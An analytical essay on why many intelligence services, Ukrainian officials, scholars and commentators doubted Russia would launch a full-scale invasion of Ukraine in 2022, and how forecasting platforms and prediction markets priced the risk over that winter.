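Ukraine received the earliest and most frequent warnings. The CIA and MI6 sent memos at the end of October. In mid-November Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, told Zelenskyy that an invasion was a matter of "when", and that "you can't fatten up a pig on market day". Around the same time a senior American official told Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, and Zelenskyy's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, to start digging trenches. Kuleba recalled that they asked for details and were given none.

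Ukraine's intelligence officers were more worried than its politicians. On 20 November 2021 Kyrylo Budanov, head of the military intelligence agency, HUR, said publicly that Russia was preparing to invade in January or February, and that his agency's estimate of the timing nearly matched the Americans'. The domestic security service, the SBU, noticed that Russian recruiters, who had concentrated on senior officials, were now also approaching chauffeurs and minor officials.

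On 12 January, Burns briefed Zelenskyy in Kyiv about the Hostomel plan. A week later, Zelenskyy said in a video address that he "sincerely believed" there would be no major war in 2022, that Ukrainians would be barbecuing as usual in the summer, and that they should not rush out "to stock up on food and matches".

Several Ukrainian sources in the 2026 reconstruction say that Yermak had convinced the president that Russia was bluffing. Yermak thought that Russia worked through deniable, hybrid methods and would not choose a dramatic invasion that would cut it off from the West for good. He was also one of the few Ukrainian officials in regular contact with Moscow, mainly with Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff, about Donbas. Any reassurance Kozak gave him was probably sincere, because Putin had not told Kozak about the plan, and Kozak knew less about it than the CIA did. Babel reports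 that Kozak telephoned Yermak on 24 February to say that it was time for Ukraine to surrender, and that Yermak swore at him and hung up.

In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a message from the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus, telling Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, that his men were in position and would soon be in Kyiv. A well-informed source said Zelenskyy was shown the recording and remained unconvinced. The commander might have been boasting or have misunderstood his orders. But the message was private, so unless he expected the Ukrainians to be listening, it was much stronger evidence than another column of tanks. Few people around the president pressed him on it. One senior official said many of them were uneasy, but seemed to have decided "that the safest thing was to agree with the president".

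Some officers prepared anyway. In January a small group at HUR began what they described as a month-long training exercise, rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash. When the month passed without a war, they extended the exercise by another. The army's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, led his senior officers through table-top exercises that included a simulated attack on Kyiv. But he could not legally move large numbers of troops without martial law, and such movements would have been hard to hide.

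On 22 February Zaluzhnyi asked for martial law at a meeting of Ukraine's security council, and the defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, supported him. Zelenskyy still feared panic, and the council voted for a state of emergency instead. The same day, Babel reports, the Belarusian defence minister assured Reznikov that no attack would come from Belarus. On the evening before the invasion, Zaluzhnyi and his generals laid mines off Odesa and ordered some units to better positions. One general said they could have been prosecuted if Russia had not invaded.

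Even Ukrainian officers who expected fighting mostly expected it in Donbas. Gustafson and colleagues found that these officers thought the northern force was a diversion and the terrain north of Kyiv was poor for an offensive. As a result, the Russians outnumbered the defenders there by 12 to 1 at the start.

### Iraq, hidden sources and Sullivan's reply

The United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq with intelligence that it had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. France and Germany opposed the war. One European foreign minister reminded Blinken of Iraq during a heated conversation in the winter before the invasion of Ukraine, saying "back then I was one of those who believed you". John Foreman, Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, tried every fortnight to persuade his NATO colleagues there, and called their distrust "definitely a legacy of Iraq".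 Some Europeans also thought that Washington had badly overestimated the Afghan government, which had fallen only a few months earlier.

To protect their sources, the Americans and British also withheld raw intercepts and did not say what kind of human sources they had. According to the extracts on Seenthis, this annoyed the French and Germans in particular, because they had long suspected that Washington and London sometimes concealed the basis of their intelligence to make it seem more certain than it was. A German official told Michaels much the same about that winter's disclosures.

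Some of the published claims also sounded odd. Many people found it absurd when Britain announced on 22 January that Moscow wanted to make Yevhen Murayev, a marginal former member of parliament, Ukraine's prime minister.

In Kyiv the Americans' actions also seemed to contradict their warnings. Reznikov visited the Pentagon in November and asked whether his hosts, who were so sure of an invasion, would send more and better weapons. They refused. He compared the situation to having a neighbour with three days to live: "You'll offer them pity, but you won't give them expensive medicines." Washington held back partly because it expected Ukraine to lose quickly. But according to Jones, Zelenskyy reasoned that if the danger were so urgent, the weapons would have come much earlier.

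Jake Sullivan said the Europeans were convinced an invasion made no sense, and he rejected the view that American secrecy was the problem. He called the evidence the Americans had presented "overwhelming" and said they had not held back anything that "would have made all the difference".

An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of distrusting a report from the effect of already thinking an invasion unlikely. Suppose an analyst in Paris thinks a full-scale invasion has a 10% chance. She then hears of a Russian plan to seize Kyiv's airport. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Russia would have such a plan if it meant to invade, and a 10% chance if it were bluffing. If she trusts the report completely, her estimate rises to about 36%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the report is spin, which she would have heard whatever Russia intended, her estimate rises only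 to about 13%. Distrust removes most of the report's effect, but even with complete trust she would think an invasion unlikely because her initial estimate was so low.

Several facts support Sullivan. Zelenskyy doubted the Chechen message even though his own border guards had intercepted it, so hidden sources cannot explain his disbelief. The Baltic governments believed the warning even though they do not belong to the close intelligence-sharing group that includes Britain and Canada. De Poncins also attributed the disagreement to differing views of Putin, although he was speaking only about the information on troops.

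Some of the sceptics were still open to evidence, so Sullivan goes too far if he means that nothing could have persuaded them. Poland changed its mind because of new intelligence, and so did the DRM on the last evening. That intelligence may not have existed in December, so these cases do not prove that the Americans were hiding something decisive, but raw intercepts might have persuaded a few sceptics earlier. Sullivan's claim is more convincing for Kyiv than for Paris and Berlin.

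### What changed inside the services

One European intelligence officer was furious about the failure and pushed for an internal inquiry, saying that predicting the next war was the whole point of an intelligence service and that "we completely messed it up". Others were less apologetic. A European official said that they had thought it "completely insane" to imagine that Russia could walk into Kyiv and install a puppet government, and that it was indeed insane. This is a good defence of their judgement that such a plan would fail, but governments also needed to know whether Putin would try it.

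American officials say many partner services became more interested in working with the CIA afterwards. A German official said the main lesson was to work with worst-case scenarios much more. That could prepare governments better without improving their forecasts, and NATO had already done something like it before the war. Jones writes that after about a month of American briefings, the allies agreed to start planning in case the intelligence was right, even if they still disagreed about it.

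### Whether Zelenskyy's calm helped Ukraine

Ukraine's government had no such arrangement, and people there still argue about how much harm that did. In August 2022 Zelenskyy defended his silence to Isabelle Khurshudyan in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*. He said that if he had told people to prepare, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month from the previous October, people would have fled, and the Russians "would have taken us in three days". Most Ukrainians stayed, he said, and "those are the people who stopped everything". A general in HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, agreed that a public alarm would probably have caused the country to collapse.

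The interview caused the first serious wave of public criticism of Zelenskyy since the invasion. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Sevgil Musaieva, the editor of the news site Ukrainska Pravda, was offended by the suggestion that Ukrainians would have run. She wanted the money weighed against the lives lost and the people who came under occupation. The writer Kateryna Babkina called the failure to warn families in threatened areas "a crime". Valerii Pekar, who teaches at a Kyiv business school, replied that the American warnings had been all over the news, and that anyone who had not packed a rucksack had only themselves to blame.

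Zelenskyy's $7 billion figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because earlier in the same interview he said the economy lost $5 billion to $7 billion a month after the full-scale invasion began. He was assuming that a warning would have done as much economic damage as the war. He also said Ukrainians were withdrawing money throughout December, January and February, so his reassurances did not prevent the financial harm, though they may have limited it.

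Zelensky's silence was also probably not purely a calculation. He told Khurshudyan both that "we believed there will be an invasion" and that nobody could have believed in what came. His behaviour that winter fits the second statement better. If he did not expect a full-scale invasion, he was not consciously sacrificing the safety of some towns to save the state, even if his silence had that effect.

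Zaluzhnyi says that the lack of preparation badly hurt Ukraine and that martial law should have come "in January, or in February at the latest". Ukraine's 12-to-1 disadvantage north of Kyiv and its narrow win at Hostomel support him. The losses in the south are less clear evidence, because traitors inside the SBU contributed to some of them. Neither Zaluzhnyi nor Zelensky is a neutral witness, since they may run against each other for president.

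Zelenskyy and Zaluzhnyi were also arguing about somewhat different things, since Zelenskyy's reasons were mainly against warning the public, while Zaluzhnyi wanted to move troops. Some Ukrainians who accepted the president's fear of panic still asked why nobody had stocked blood banks or dug trenches along the northern border. In January, it was hard to separate military preparation from public warning, because martial law would have alarmed everyone and, Zelenskyy feared, let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a war. His caution was easier to defend then, and nobody can show that the country would have held together through weeks of official alarm.

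By 22 February, the decision to avoid martial law for fear of causing panic was much harder to defend. Putin had recognised the two separatist republics and ordered forces into them, many Western embassies had evacuated or cut their staff, and Ukraine's security council was voting for a state of emergency anyway. Martial law could hardly have added much to the panic, and it would have given Zaluzhnyi two days to move his forces legally before the invasion.

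## The view that an invasion would cost Putin too much, held by many scholars and commentators

Many scholars and commentators agreed with the French and German intelligence services, for much the same reason. They thought a full-scale invasion would hurt Russia so badly that Putin, who could see this too, would not order one. Because they published their arguments at the time, we can see how they reasoned and how sure each of them was.

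### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise was that Russia would lose a great deal in a full-scale invasion even if its army won. Hardly anyone disputed this. In December 2021 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, began publishing its *Forecast Series* on what Putin would do. The *Forecast Series* said an invasion would be Moscow's largest and riskiest military operation since it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and far more complex than either American war against Iraq. Russia would probably suffer many thousands of casualties. If it won, Putin would have to rebuild Ukraine and give it a new government and security forces.

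Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, was most worried about the occupation in *Is Vladimir Putin really willing to invade Ukraine?* He expected Russia to "rule the battlefield" at first, but then to have to hold cities such as Kharkiv and Dnipro against an insurgency. Most people in Donbas had probably been willing to accept Russian control, but Ukrainians elsewhere would see the Russians as invaders, and many had weapons and training. Dead and wounded soldiers would keep coming home, and Russia would face sanctions. Galeotti questioned what it would gain in return.

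The second premise was that these costs would threaten Putin's hold on power. The political scientists Greene and Robertson (2021) argued this in the Washington Post on 9 December, in *Threatening to invade Ukraine will help Putin at home. Actually invading won’t*. They wrote that Putin put keeping power above everything else, and had abandoned good ideas, such as breaking up powerful monopolies, when these threatened his power. He needed to be reasonably popular, they argued, because a popular ruler can spend less on police and worry less about rivals in the elite. Propaganda helped him, but it couldn't change how people felt about what mattered most to them, especially the economy. So he had kept his wars abroad short, as in Georgia and Crimea, or used proxies and mercenaries.

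A full-scale invasion would break all of these habits. It would need huge numbers of regular troops, many of whom would die, and bring sanctions on an economy already struggling with the pandemic and inflation. Greene and Robertson noted that 44% of Russians already thought the country was heading in the wrong direction, and only 17% thought Russians and Ukrainians should share a government. A Kennan Institute blog post gave a similar figure, 19%, for those who wanted the two countries merged. In *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*, the first of the Institute for the Study of War's forecasts, Kagan, Bugayova and colleagues recalled that anger over Soviet deaths in Afghanistan had helped cause the collapse of the Soviet Union.

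Crimea was the obvious counterexample. After Russia annexed it, Putin's approval ratings stayed above 80% for four years, even though the economy did badly. Greene and Robertson replied that the annexation had involved a few thousand men and almost no bloodshed. Henry Hale, who studies Russian public opinion, raised the harder problem in *Would Putin's Own People Punish Him for Invading Ukraine?* (2022) that Putin might be threatening Ukraine partly because his support at home was falling. Hale thought Russians could punish Putin for a big war, but it was less clear when or how, and that uncertainty made the prospect of punishment a weak deterrent.

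The third premise was that Putin could see all this. Galeotti supported it by contrasting Putin's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, with Dmitry Ustinov, who held the post in 1979. The Soviet general staff knew then that Afghanistan would be almost impossible to subdue, but Ustinov kept this from Leonid Brezhnev and told him the war would be over in six months. Galeotti thought Shoigu was no such crony. Shoigu had reportedly been lukewarm about seizing Crimea, and the military seemed to trust him to pass on realistic assessments. This argument was better than simply assuming that Putin was well informed, but it relied on second-hand impressions of one man.

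The last step in the argument was that Putin could get more by threatening to invade than by invading. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London institute, argued this on 21 December, in a passage that Davlikanova and Kompantseva (2022) reproduce in *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?* He found it "hard to see how rolling tanks across the border would serve Russia's aims" when Russia had cheaper, more controllable ways to do damage. He thought Moscow was trying to panic the West into concessions, and was in a hurry because it could not keep its troops on the border for long.

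Others thought Putin already had what he wanted. *A Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, an article in the National Interest, argued that NATO was unlikely to admit a country that did not control its own territory, so the unresolved conflict in Donbas was keeping Ukraine out with little effort. Charles Dunlap, a law professor and retired US Air Force general, told reporters in February that Putin had shown Ukrainians that nobody would send troops to help them. Asked whether Putin would launch a major invasion, Dunlap said, "I don't think Putin will do that," according to Duke Today's *Neither War Nor Quick Solution Expected in Russia-Ukraine Standoff, Experts Say*.

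This last step was weaker than it looked. Threats work only if the other side concedes something, and Washington and NATO had rejected Russia's main demands by the end of January. Greene and Robertson also expected little from diplomacy, and predicted a long confrontation rather than war or reconciliation. But as Lee pointed out in January, Putin would soon have to use his forces or send them home, and without a deal he would have gained little by deploying them.

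### How sure they were

People who made nearly the same argument differed widely in their confidence. Greene and Robertson asked whether their reasoning ruled out war and answered "No." A King's College London notice about their article included that caveat in its title, *Invasion of Ukraine unlikely....but not impossible* (2021).

Galeotti (2021) was more cautious still, writing in The Moscow Times on 23 November that "we don’t know — and probably the Kremlin doesn’t know yet, either". A month later, according to The Strategist's *Russia playing ‘heavy-metal diplomacy’ with Ukraine* (2021), he thought war was not Putin's "Plan A or even Plan B", though he agreed that this build-up far surpassed earlier, more theatrical ones.

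In mid-February, Galeotti (2022) wrote in *Invading Ukraine would signal a dark evolution of Vladimir Putin’s regime* that he expected Russia to survive sanctions, since it had more than £465 billion in reserves. But he thought the economic damage would ruin the government's plans to win back discontented voters before the 2024 presidential election. He also worked out which of his own assumptions would have to be wrong if Putin invaded anyway. Either Putin's advisers were hiding the consequences from him, or he did not care, or he believed that Russia, his regime or his place in history was in mortal danger.

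The Institute for the Study of War became more definite over the winter. In December it forecast that Putin was "very unlikely" to invade unoccupied Ukraine that winter. Its analysts said they could not dismiss the possibility and urged governments to prepare, but also suggested that Putin "may have no intention of invading Ukraine at all" and might be using the threat to distract the West. They expected him to prepare the Russian public before starting such a war, and said a change in his messaging would be a critical sign. But Russian officials were still denying any plan to attack, and a leader who wants to surprise his enemy has good reason not to change his messaging beforehand.

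Kagan, Clark and colleagues (2022) updated the forecast on 27 January. Their first prediction was that Russia "will not conduct a full mechanized invasion" to take the whole country that winter. They marked this "unchanged", although the earlier version had called such an invasion only "very unlikely". They also added the argument that seizing Kyiv would unite NATO and use up most of Putin's leverage, whereas a limited attack would divide the allies and leave him able to threaten more. They compared this to a hostage-taking, which puts more pressure on everyone while the hostage is alive.

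Kagan and colleagues had also looked closely at the troops. The units opposite south-eastern Ukraine had mostly arrived as whole regiments and brigades and had trained together in large exercises. The units opposite the north were separate battalion groups taken from many different formations, and had held few such exercises. Kagan and colleagues therefore predicted that Russian forces would openly enter the occupied part of Donbas by mid-February, perhaps alongside air and missile strikes across the country. Russia sent troops into Donbas about a week later than predicted, and attacked Kyiv from the north two days after that. Like the Polish intelligence service, Kagan and colleagues had noticed a real weakness in the northern force and taken it as a sign that Russia would not use that force for a big attack.

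Other forecasts were much more confident. *Putin Is Bluffing*, by the Russian economist Inozemtsev (2021), said on 6 December that Putin could not afford to invade and that the West should ignore him. An article in New Eastern Europe (2022) on 2 February said the Kremlin had "everything to lose", because a war would distract it and give the opposition a chance to act. Thompson's *Why Putin Won't Invade Ukraine*, in Forbes, listed Putin's aversion to risk, the burden of occupation, a stronger NATO, sanctions and opposition at home, and concluded that an invasion looked "both foolish and unlikely". The list was good evidence that an invasion would be foolish, but that made it unlikely only if Putin agreed.

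Some people also ridiculed the warnings. Before the war, the well-known military strategist Edward Luttwak argued that "Putin is not a fool" and called the American intelligence agencies "hysterical" and "always wrong", as quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Four days after the invasion, Luttwak (2022) explained why he had disbelieved the agencies. He thought Russia could avoid serious economic damage only if the war ended almost at once, and that taking Ukraine so quickly would require at least half a million soldiers. The Americans had counted 127,000, then 150,000, and he saw no sign that Russia was emptying its distant bases to find more. He had also considered Putin "a very patient hunter" who waited for a sure shot.

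Alexander gave Luttwak a C. He praised Luttwak for insisting that Ukraine would be hard to conquer when almost everyone expected Russia to win quickly, but marked him down for insulting people who turned out to be right. He suspected that Luttwak's expertise covered how many troops an invasion takes but not what Putin would do. This seems fair, though, as Alexander acknowledged, one case is not much to judge anyone by.

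On 19 February the columnist Dyer (2022) still predicted that there would "not be a hot war in Europe, or even a new Cold War". He said the Ukrainians did not believe the warnings either, which was true of their president but not of the head of their military intelligence.

Several sceptics admitted their mistake on the day of the invasion. Dunlap added a note to his blog post *No, Russia won’t launch a major military invasion of the Ukraine*, saying that Russia had invaded "despite my earlier optimism". Hot Air's *So the intelligence about a Russian attack on Ukraine was right* (2022) quotes the British commentator Daniel Hannan, who had thought the warnings "unduly alarmist", and reports that the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, had not believed Putin was "crazy enough" to attack.

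A few sceptics questioned the evidence that Russia planned to invade, without relying mainly on the argument about costs. *Misreading signs of Putin's war preparation in Ukraine*, an article in the Dutch magazine Clingendael Spectator, argued that Russia's latest deployments did not prove it had been planning an offensive from the start, because after three months of tension they might be a response to that tension or a bargaining tool.

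### What American scholars expected

A small part of the field published forecasts. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project surveyed the field more widely. From 16 December, its researchers contacted 4,798 international relations scholars at American universities and colleges. Roughly half the respondents received questions about Russia and Ukraine, and the rest received questions about China and Taiwan.

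*Poll* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues, 2022), an article in Foreign Policy, reported the answers of the 362 scholars who had responded to the question on Russia by 27 January. Of these scholars, 56% expected Russia to use force within a year, 20% did not, and 24% did not know. Nearly three in four of those who gave a definite answer therefore expected Russia to use force. Only about 11% of the scholars who answered the question on Taiwan expected China to use force there, so the respondents were not simply predicting war everywhere.

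TRIP's question was very broad, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that most scholars dismissed the danger. It asked whether Russia would use military force against Ukraine's forces, or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. An air strike or an advance of a few kilometres beyond the separatists' lines would have counted. In January, Kagan and colleagues forecast that there would be no full-scale invasion, but they could reasonably have answered yes because they thought missile strikes and limited ground attacks were possible.

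Anyone who expected a full-scale invasion within the year should have answered yes to the poll, so at most 56% of the scholars expected one, and the true share could have been far lower. Only the 20% who answered no clearly thought Russia would not attack at all. The 56% is the share who said yes, whether they were almost certain or only just persuaded, and not the probability that scholars gave to an attack.

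The researchers asked respondents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The average was about 6.3, based on counts in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) that include a few later answers. These counts do not give separate confidence ratings for the people who said yes.

Specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe answered much like everyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* lists the answers of 60 of them: 36 (60%) expected Russia to use force, 12 did not, and 12 did not know. The Foreign Policy article gives 58% for other respondents, a difference that means little with so small a group. The gap was wider for specialists in international security, 62% of whom expected force, compared with 51% of their colleagues. Answers changed little over the six weeks, even though Russian troops entered Belarus and the British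 and American governments accused Moscow of planning to replace the government in Kyiv during that time.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the regional specialists' answers, found it striking that nobody had asked about a full-scale invasion. He also thought the specialists were well behind two Washington Post reporters, who on 3 December had described American warnings of an offensive with 175,000 troops. He is right about the wording, but the comparison is a little unfair because the reporters were relaying what intelligence officials believed, while TRIP asked scholars for their own forecasts. Still, the scholars could read the Post, and many evidently did not find the warning decisive.

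Only 16% of the scholars TRIP contacted answered any of its questions, and those with strong views may have been more willing to take part. Full professors were also overrepresented: they made up 41% of respondents but 34% of the field.

### What the public expected

In the last ten days of January 2022, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, surveyed 5,529 people online in seven EU countries. According to ECFR's *The crisis of European security* (2022), majorities in six of them thought Russia was likely to invade Ukraine again that year: 73% in Poland, 64% in Romania, 55% in Sweden, 52% in Germany, and 51% in both France and Italy. In Finland 44% thought so, which was still the most common answer. The margin of error was about three points in the larger countries, so the true share in Germany, France and Italy may have been below half.

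In the United States, YouGov found in late January that 47% of adults expected an invasion and 38% were unsure.

The ECFR survey shows that large numbers of Europeans took the danger seriously while many prominent commentators were explaining why a big war made no sense. It does not show that ordinary people in France and Germany understood Putin better than their intelligence services did. ECFR asked about another invasion, which could have meant fighting in Donbas, and the French and German services could also imagine a limited attack there.

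### How common the cost argument was

Olena Davlikanova and Larysa Kompantseva, two Ukrainian academics, reviewed what Western think tanks had written in the year before the invasion. They presented nine assessments from Belgium, Germany, Britain and the United States, and labelled each by how likely it made an invasion seem. Five labels amount to "unlikely", two to "likely", and two to "possible" over a longer period. Davlikanova and Kompantseva concluded that the analysts had understood the costs of an invasion well, and that this had stopped most of them from taking the possibility of one seriously.

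That describes Giles's article well, but nine assessments cannot show what most think tanks believed. The academics explain how they chose the countries but not how they chose the individual analysts. At least three of the nine assessments were written between April and July 2021, before the autumn build-up, so they were not about the winter crisis. The table also wrongly attributes a passage by Kagan and colleagues to Gustav Gressel of ECFR, as its own footnote shows. Some of the labels are debatable too, such as "likely" for a passage in which Martin Russell of the European Parliament's research service says that more talks might give Putin time to prepare an attack.

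In the second half of their study, Davlikanova and Kompantseva used a Ukrainian monitoring service to search American and British media for the words "war", "Russia" and "Ukraine", and found 662 American items and 164 British ones. They argue that headlines changed from asking in April 2021 whether war was possible to warning in November that Russia could invade, and that analysts should have noticed. But the November headlines they quote mostly reported American government warnings, so they added little independent evidence. Coverage had also surged in April, when no invasion followed, so treating heavy coverage as a sign of war would have produced a false alarm.

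Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, found that prominent English-language forecasts overwhelmingly called an all-out invasion improbable, but acknowledged that a more systematic survey was needed. Some observers at the time saw expert opinion differently. On 27 January, Russia Matters described analysts as split. Trudolyubov (2022), in *A War That Is Both Impossible and Imminent*, wrote that he could not remember popular and expert opinion about a possible war ever being so far apart. Nobody he knew in Moscow believed that war was imminent, so he evidently thought that the experts did.

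These impressions can all be honest, because prominent commentary is a poor sample of expert opinion. Newspapers prefer writers with a clear position, but about a quarter of the scholars in the TRIP poll said they did not know. People who look back for failed predictions also tend to find the most quotable ones, and may count the same writer several times. The published forecasts show that well-informed people made the cost argument, often in prominent places, but they don't show what share of experts accepted it. The TRIP poll doesn't show this either, because its researchers did not ask how probable a full-scale invasion was.

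## The view that it could go either way, held by forecasting platforms and markets

Forecasting platforms asked users for the probability of an invasion, which the TRIP researchers had not asked scholars to estimate. Each question had a definition of an invasion and a deadline, and users could change their answer on any day. On Metaculus, which is open to anyone and doesn't involve money, the combined forecast was about 50% in mid-January 2022. It was still close to that in early February and reached 89% two days before the full-scale invasion.

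The company Good Judgment grew out of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began in the early 2010s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team dominated the tournament by finding people who consistently forecast well, whom it called superforecasters. The company puts questions to them and also runs Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. INFER, a more specialised platform funded mostly by the US government, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

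Among the prediction markets, Manifold used play money, while two small sites, Insight Prediction and Futuur, took real money. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted on 14 February that PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi, the better-known real-money markets, all avoided the question. It guessed that some of them did not want to look as if they were speculating on a war. Polymarket did add a contract around 20 February on whether Blinken and Lavrov would meet that month, according to *Interlude*, a newsletter about prediction markets.

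### The numbers by date

Metaculus opened its main question, *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021), on 11 December, and it eventually drew 1,157 forecasters. Just after the invasion, Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) listed five dated figures for the forecast and described it as "steadily increasing". The table adds figures for 31 January, 2 February and 11 February from other records of the same forecast.

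It also includes Clay Graubard, then a master's student at Oxford and co-founder of the forecasting site Global Guessing. He gave his figures on a podcast that 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers charity, recorded two months after the invasion.

| Date | Metaculus | Graubard | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | | |
| 1 January | | 62% | |
| 18 January | 52% | | |
| 31 January | 44% | | |
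| 1–2 February | 49% | 88% | |
| 11 February | about 45% | | |
| 12 February | 65% | over 90% | |
| 14 February | | | Futuur 47%, Manifold 36%, Insight Prediction 22% |
| 19 February | 75% | | |
| 20–21 February | | 99% | |
| 22 February | 89% | | |
| 23 February | | | Insight Prediction 78% |

The phrase "steadily increasing" leaves out a fall in the Metaculus forecast from 52% to 44% in the second half of January. The forecast had barely recovered by 11 February. Graubard's forecast also rose at the start of January and then fell. He said it fell because the United States and Russia were holding serious talks about European security, and France and Germany were trying to revive negotiations over the Minsk agreements. Metaculus users may have been reacting to the same news. In those weeks American and British agencies were becoming more worried because they had learned of the Hostomel plan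 and the internment lists.

The Metaculus forecast then jumped about 20 points in a day. On Friday 11 February the American government made its warnings more urgent, and *Mantic Monday* noted a jump on several platforms. Its author had ignored the warning because he could not tell what the evidence was, but he concluded that "the smart money updated a lot on it". The platforms' forecasts after that Friday therefore depended partly on how much their users trusted American intelligence, and cannot count as independent support for it.

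Metaculus also published two combined forecasts, which are easy to confuse. The table shows the community prediction, which was based on the median user. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with better track records. On about 18 February, the community prediction was 79% and the Metaculus Prediction was 65%. Comparing that 65% with the next day's community prediction of 75% would wrongly suggest another jump.

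The weighting made the forecast less accurate that day, probably because users with better records were more cautious. The two series may also explain why *Mantic Monday* put the main platforms between about 48% and 60% on 14 February, although the community prediction was already 65% two days earlier.

The records of other groups are less complete. INFER's last combined forecast was also 89%, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative did not resolve the question until 28 February, so that figure may include forecasts made after the attack began. In a chart of the main platforms that Graubard compiled at the time, Good Judgment's superforecasters seemed to react most to news but did not do obviously better than Metaculus users, though the questions differed. One superforecaster, Robert de Neufville, told 80,000 Hours that in January he had thought an invasion unlikely.

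Samotsvety, a team that had won INFER's competitions in 2020 and 2021, says that it "correctly foresaw" the invasion and made one large bet on Insight Prediction. That bet alone put the team fourth on the site's leaderboard, which mostly shows how small the market was. Because the team had real money at stake, its claim is stronger evidence than one made only in hindsight. But its record includes no probability or date for the forecast, so we can't compare it with the others.

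### How large an invasion they expected

These forecasts were for any invasion that met a question's definition. *Mantic Monday* also reported that, if Russia invaded, forecasters gave it an 80% chance of taking Mariupol, 66% for Kharkiv, and about 30% for Kyiv. Kharkiv is a very large city outside Donbas, so forecasters who thought its capture likely were picturing more than a limited incursion. Multiplying 66% by the 48% to 60% chance of an invasion gives a 32% to 40% chance that Russia would invade and take Kharkiv. The same calculation gives 14% to 18% for Kyiv.

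After the war began, some people claimed that Metaculus users had put the chance of Russian troops entering Kyiv in 2022 at only 8% on 11 February. The Metaculus question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* did exist, and it drew 760 forecasters. But the 8% figure is unconfirmed and looks low. Entering a city is easier than capturing it, so the chance of troops entering Kyiv should have been higher than the 14% to 18% forecast for its capture.

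The 8% figure is possible, because forecasts were lower before the American warnings of 11 February. With the chance of an invasion at 45%, an 8% forecast would mean that users saw about an 18% chance of Russian troops reaching Kyiv if Russia invaded. Anyone who expected the fighting to stay in the east could have believed that. The 8% was a forecast of whether Russian troops would reach Kyiv, not of whether Russia would invade. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous", so nobody can score the forecasts on it.

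### Different definitions and deadlines

Two platforms could also report different probabilities even if their users agreed about what Russia would do, because their questions had different criteria. INFER's question required 50,000 Russian troops but would have counted a deployment into the separatist-held parts of Donbas. Metaculus described its question as about new territory, so that deployment alone might not have counted.

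Good Judgment Open asked about an invasion only indirectly. Nick-Nolan's question *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022* (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russian forces of invading. It set no minimum number of troops, but it separated an invasion of Donbas alone from one that also reached other parts of Ukraine, which made it the most informative of the three about scale. On 22 February, after Russian troops had entered Donbas, the site reminded users that the question would stay open while more than one answer was possible. The answer that included other parts of Ukraine proved correct two days later.

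The platforms' questions also had different deadlines. Those on INFER and Metaculus ran to the end of 2022, and Good Judgment Open's ran to 31 May. *Mantic Monday* found Manifold's price of 36% puzzling. Its author had tried to correct the price with play money, but it returned to its earlier level. At least one reader, however, understood the Manifold contract to run only to the end of February. If that reader was right, Manifold's traders may not have disagreed with Metaculus users. Someone who gave an invasion a 65% chance by the end of the year, and thought it slightly more likely than not to come in February if it came, should have priced the February contract at about 36%.

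Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied this problem in *Whether Is Not When*, using every trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026. Polymarket often lists the same event with several deadlines, and the prices together show when traders expect it. The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost $0.20, the one for 31 March cost $0.63, and the one for 31 December cost $0.75. Traders therefore gave a strike a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year, and about a 27% chance of coming by the end of February if it happened that year (0.20 ÷ 0.75). A reader who saw only the February price would have thought a strike unlikely.

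Fan and colleagues used this to split a forecast's score into two parts. They took the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the two doubts can be separated exactly. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 0.20 loses about 2.3 points when the event happens. Doubt about whether the strike would come accounts for 0.4 of them, and doubt about when accounts for 1.9. (This ignores the contracts with deadlines before 28 February.)

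They did the same for 282 sets of contracts on geopolitical events, and compared the prices with simple reference forecasts. The reference for whether an event would happen was how often similar events had happened, and the reference for when it would happen gave each remaining day an equal chance. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices was about timing, and almost all of that appeared once traders thought the event was at least 50% likely. The estimate for timing is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero.

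Prices also gave little warning of sudden military action. Fan and colleagues found that one day before the first news report, the price was at least $0.50 for 56% of the unscheduled events that happened, compared with all 51 interest-rate decisions. For military strikes, the median price was only $0.32. Traders also sometimes expected events too soon. On 14 January, the contract for a strike on Iran by the end of that month reached $0.78, but no strike came. American officials made the same kind of error when they named dates for the attack on Ukraine.

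A forecast with a distant deadline is a poor guide to the next two weeks. On 12 February, Metaculus users gave a 65% chance of an invasion by the end of the year. That would have meant less than a 4% chance by 24 February if they had thought the risk was the same every day, but they surely thought the coming weeks much more dangerous, because Russia could not keep its troops in the field indefinitely. If Russia would either attack soon or send its troops home, a forecast for 31 May and one for 31 December should have been close, so the difference in deadlines matters less than it first appears. But one question is not enough to establish how many users reasoned this way.

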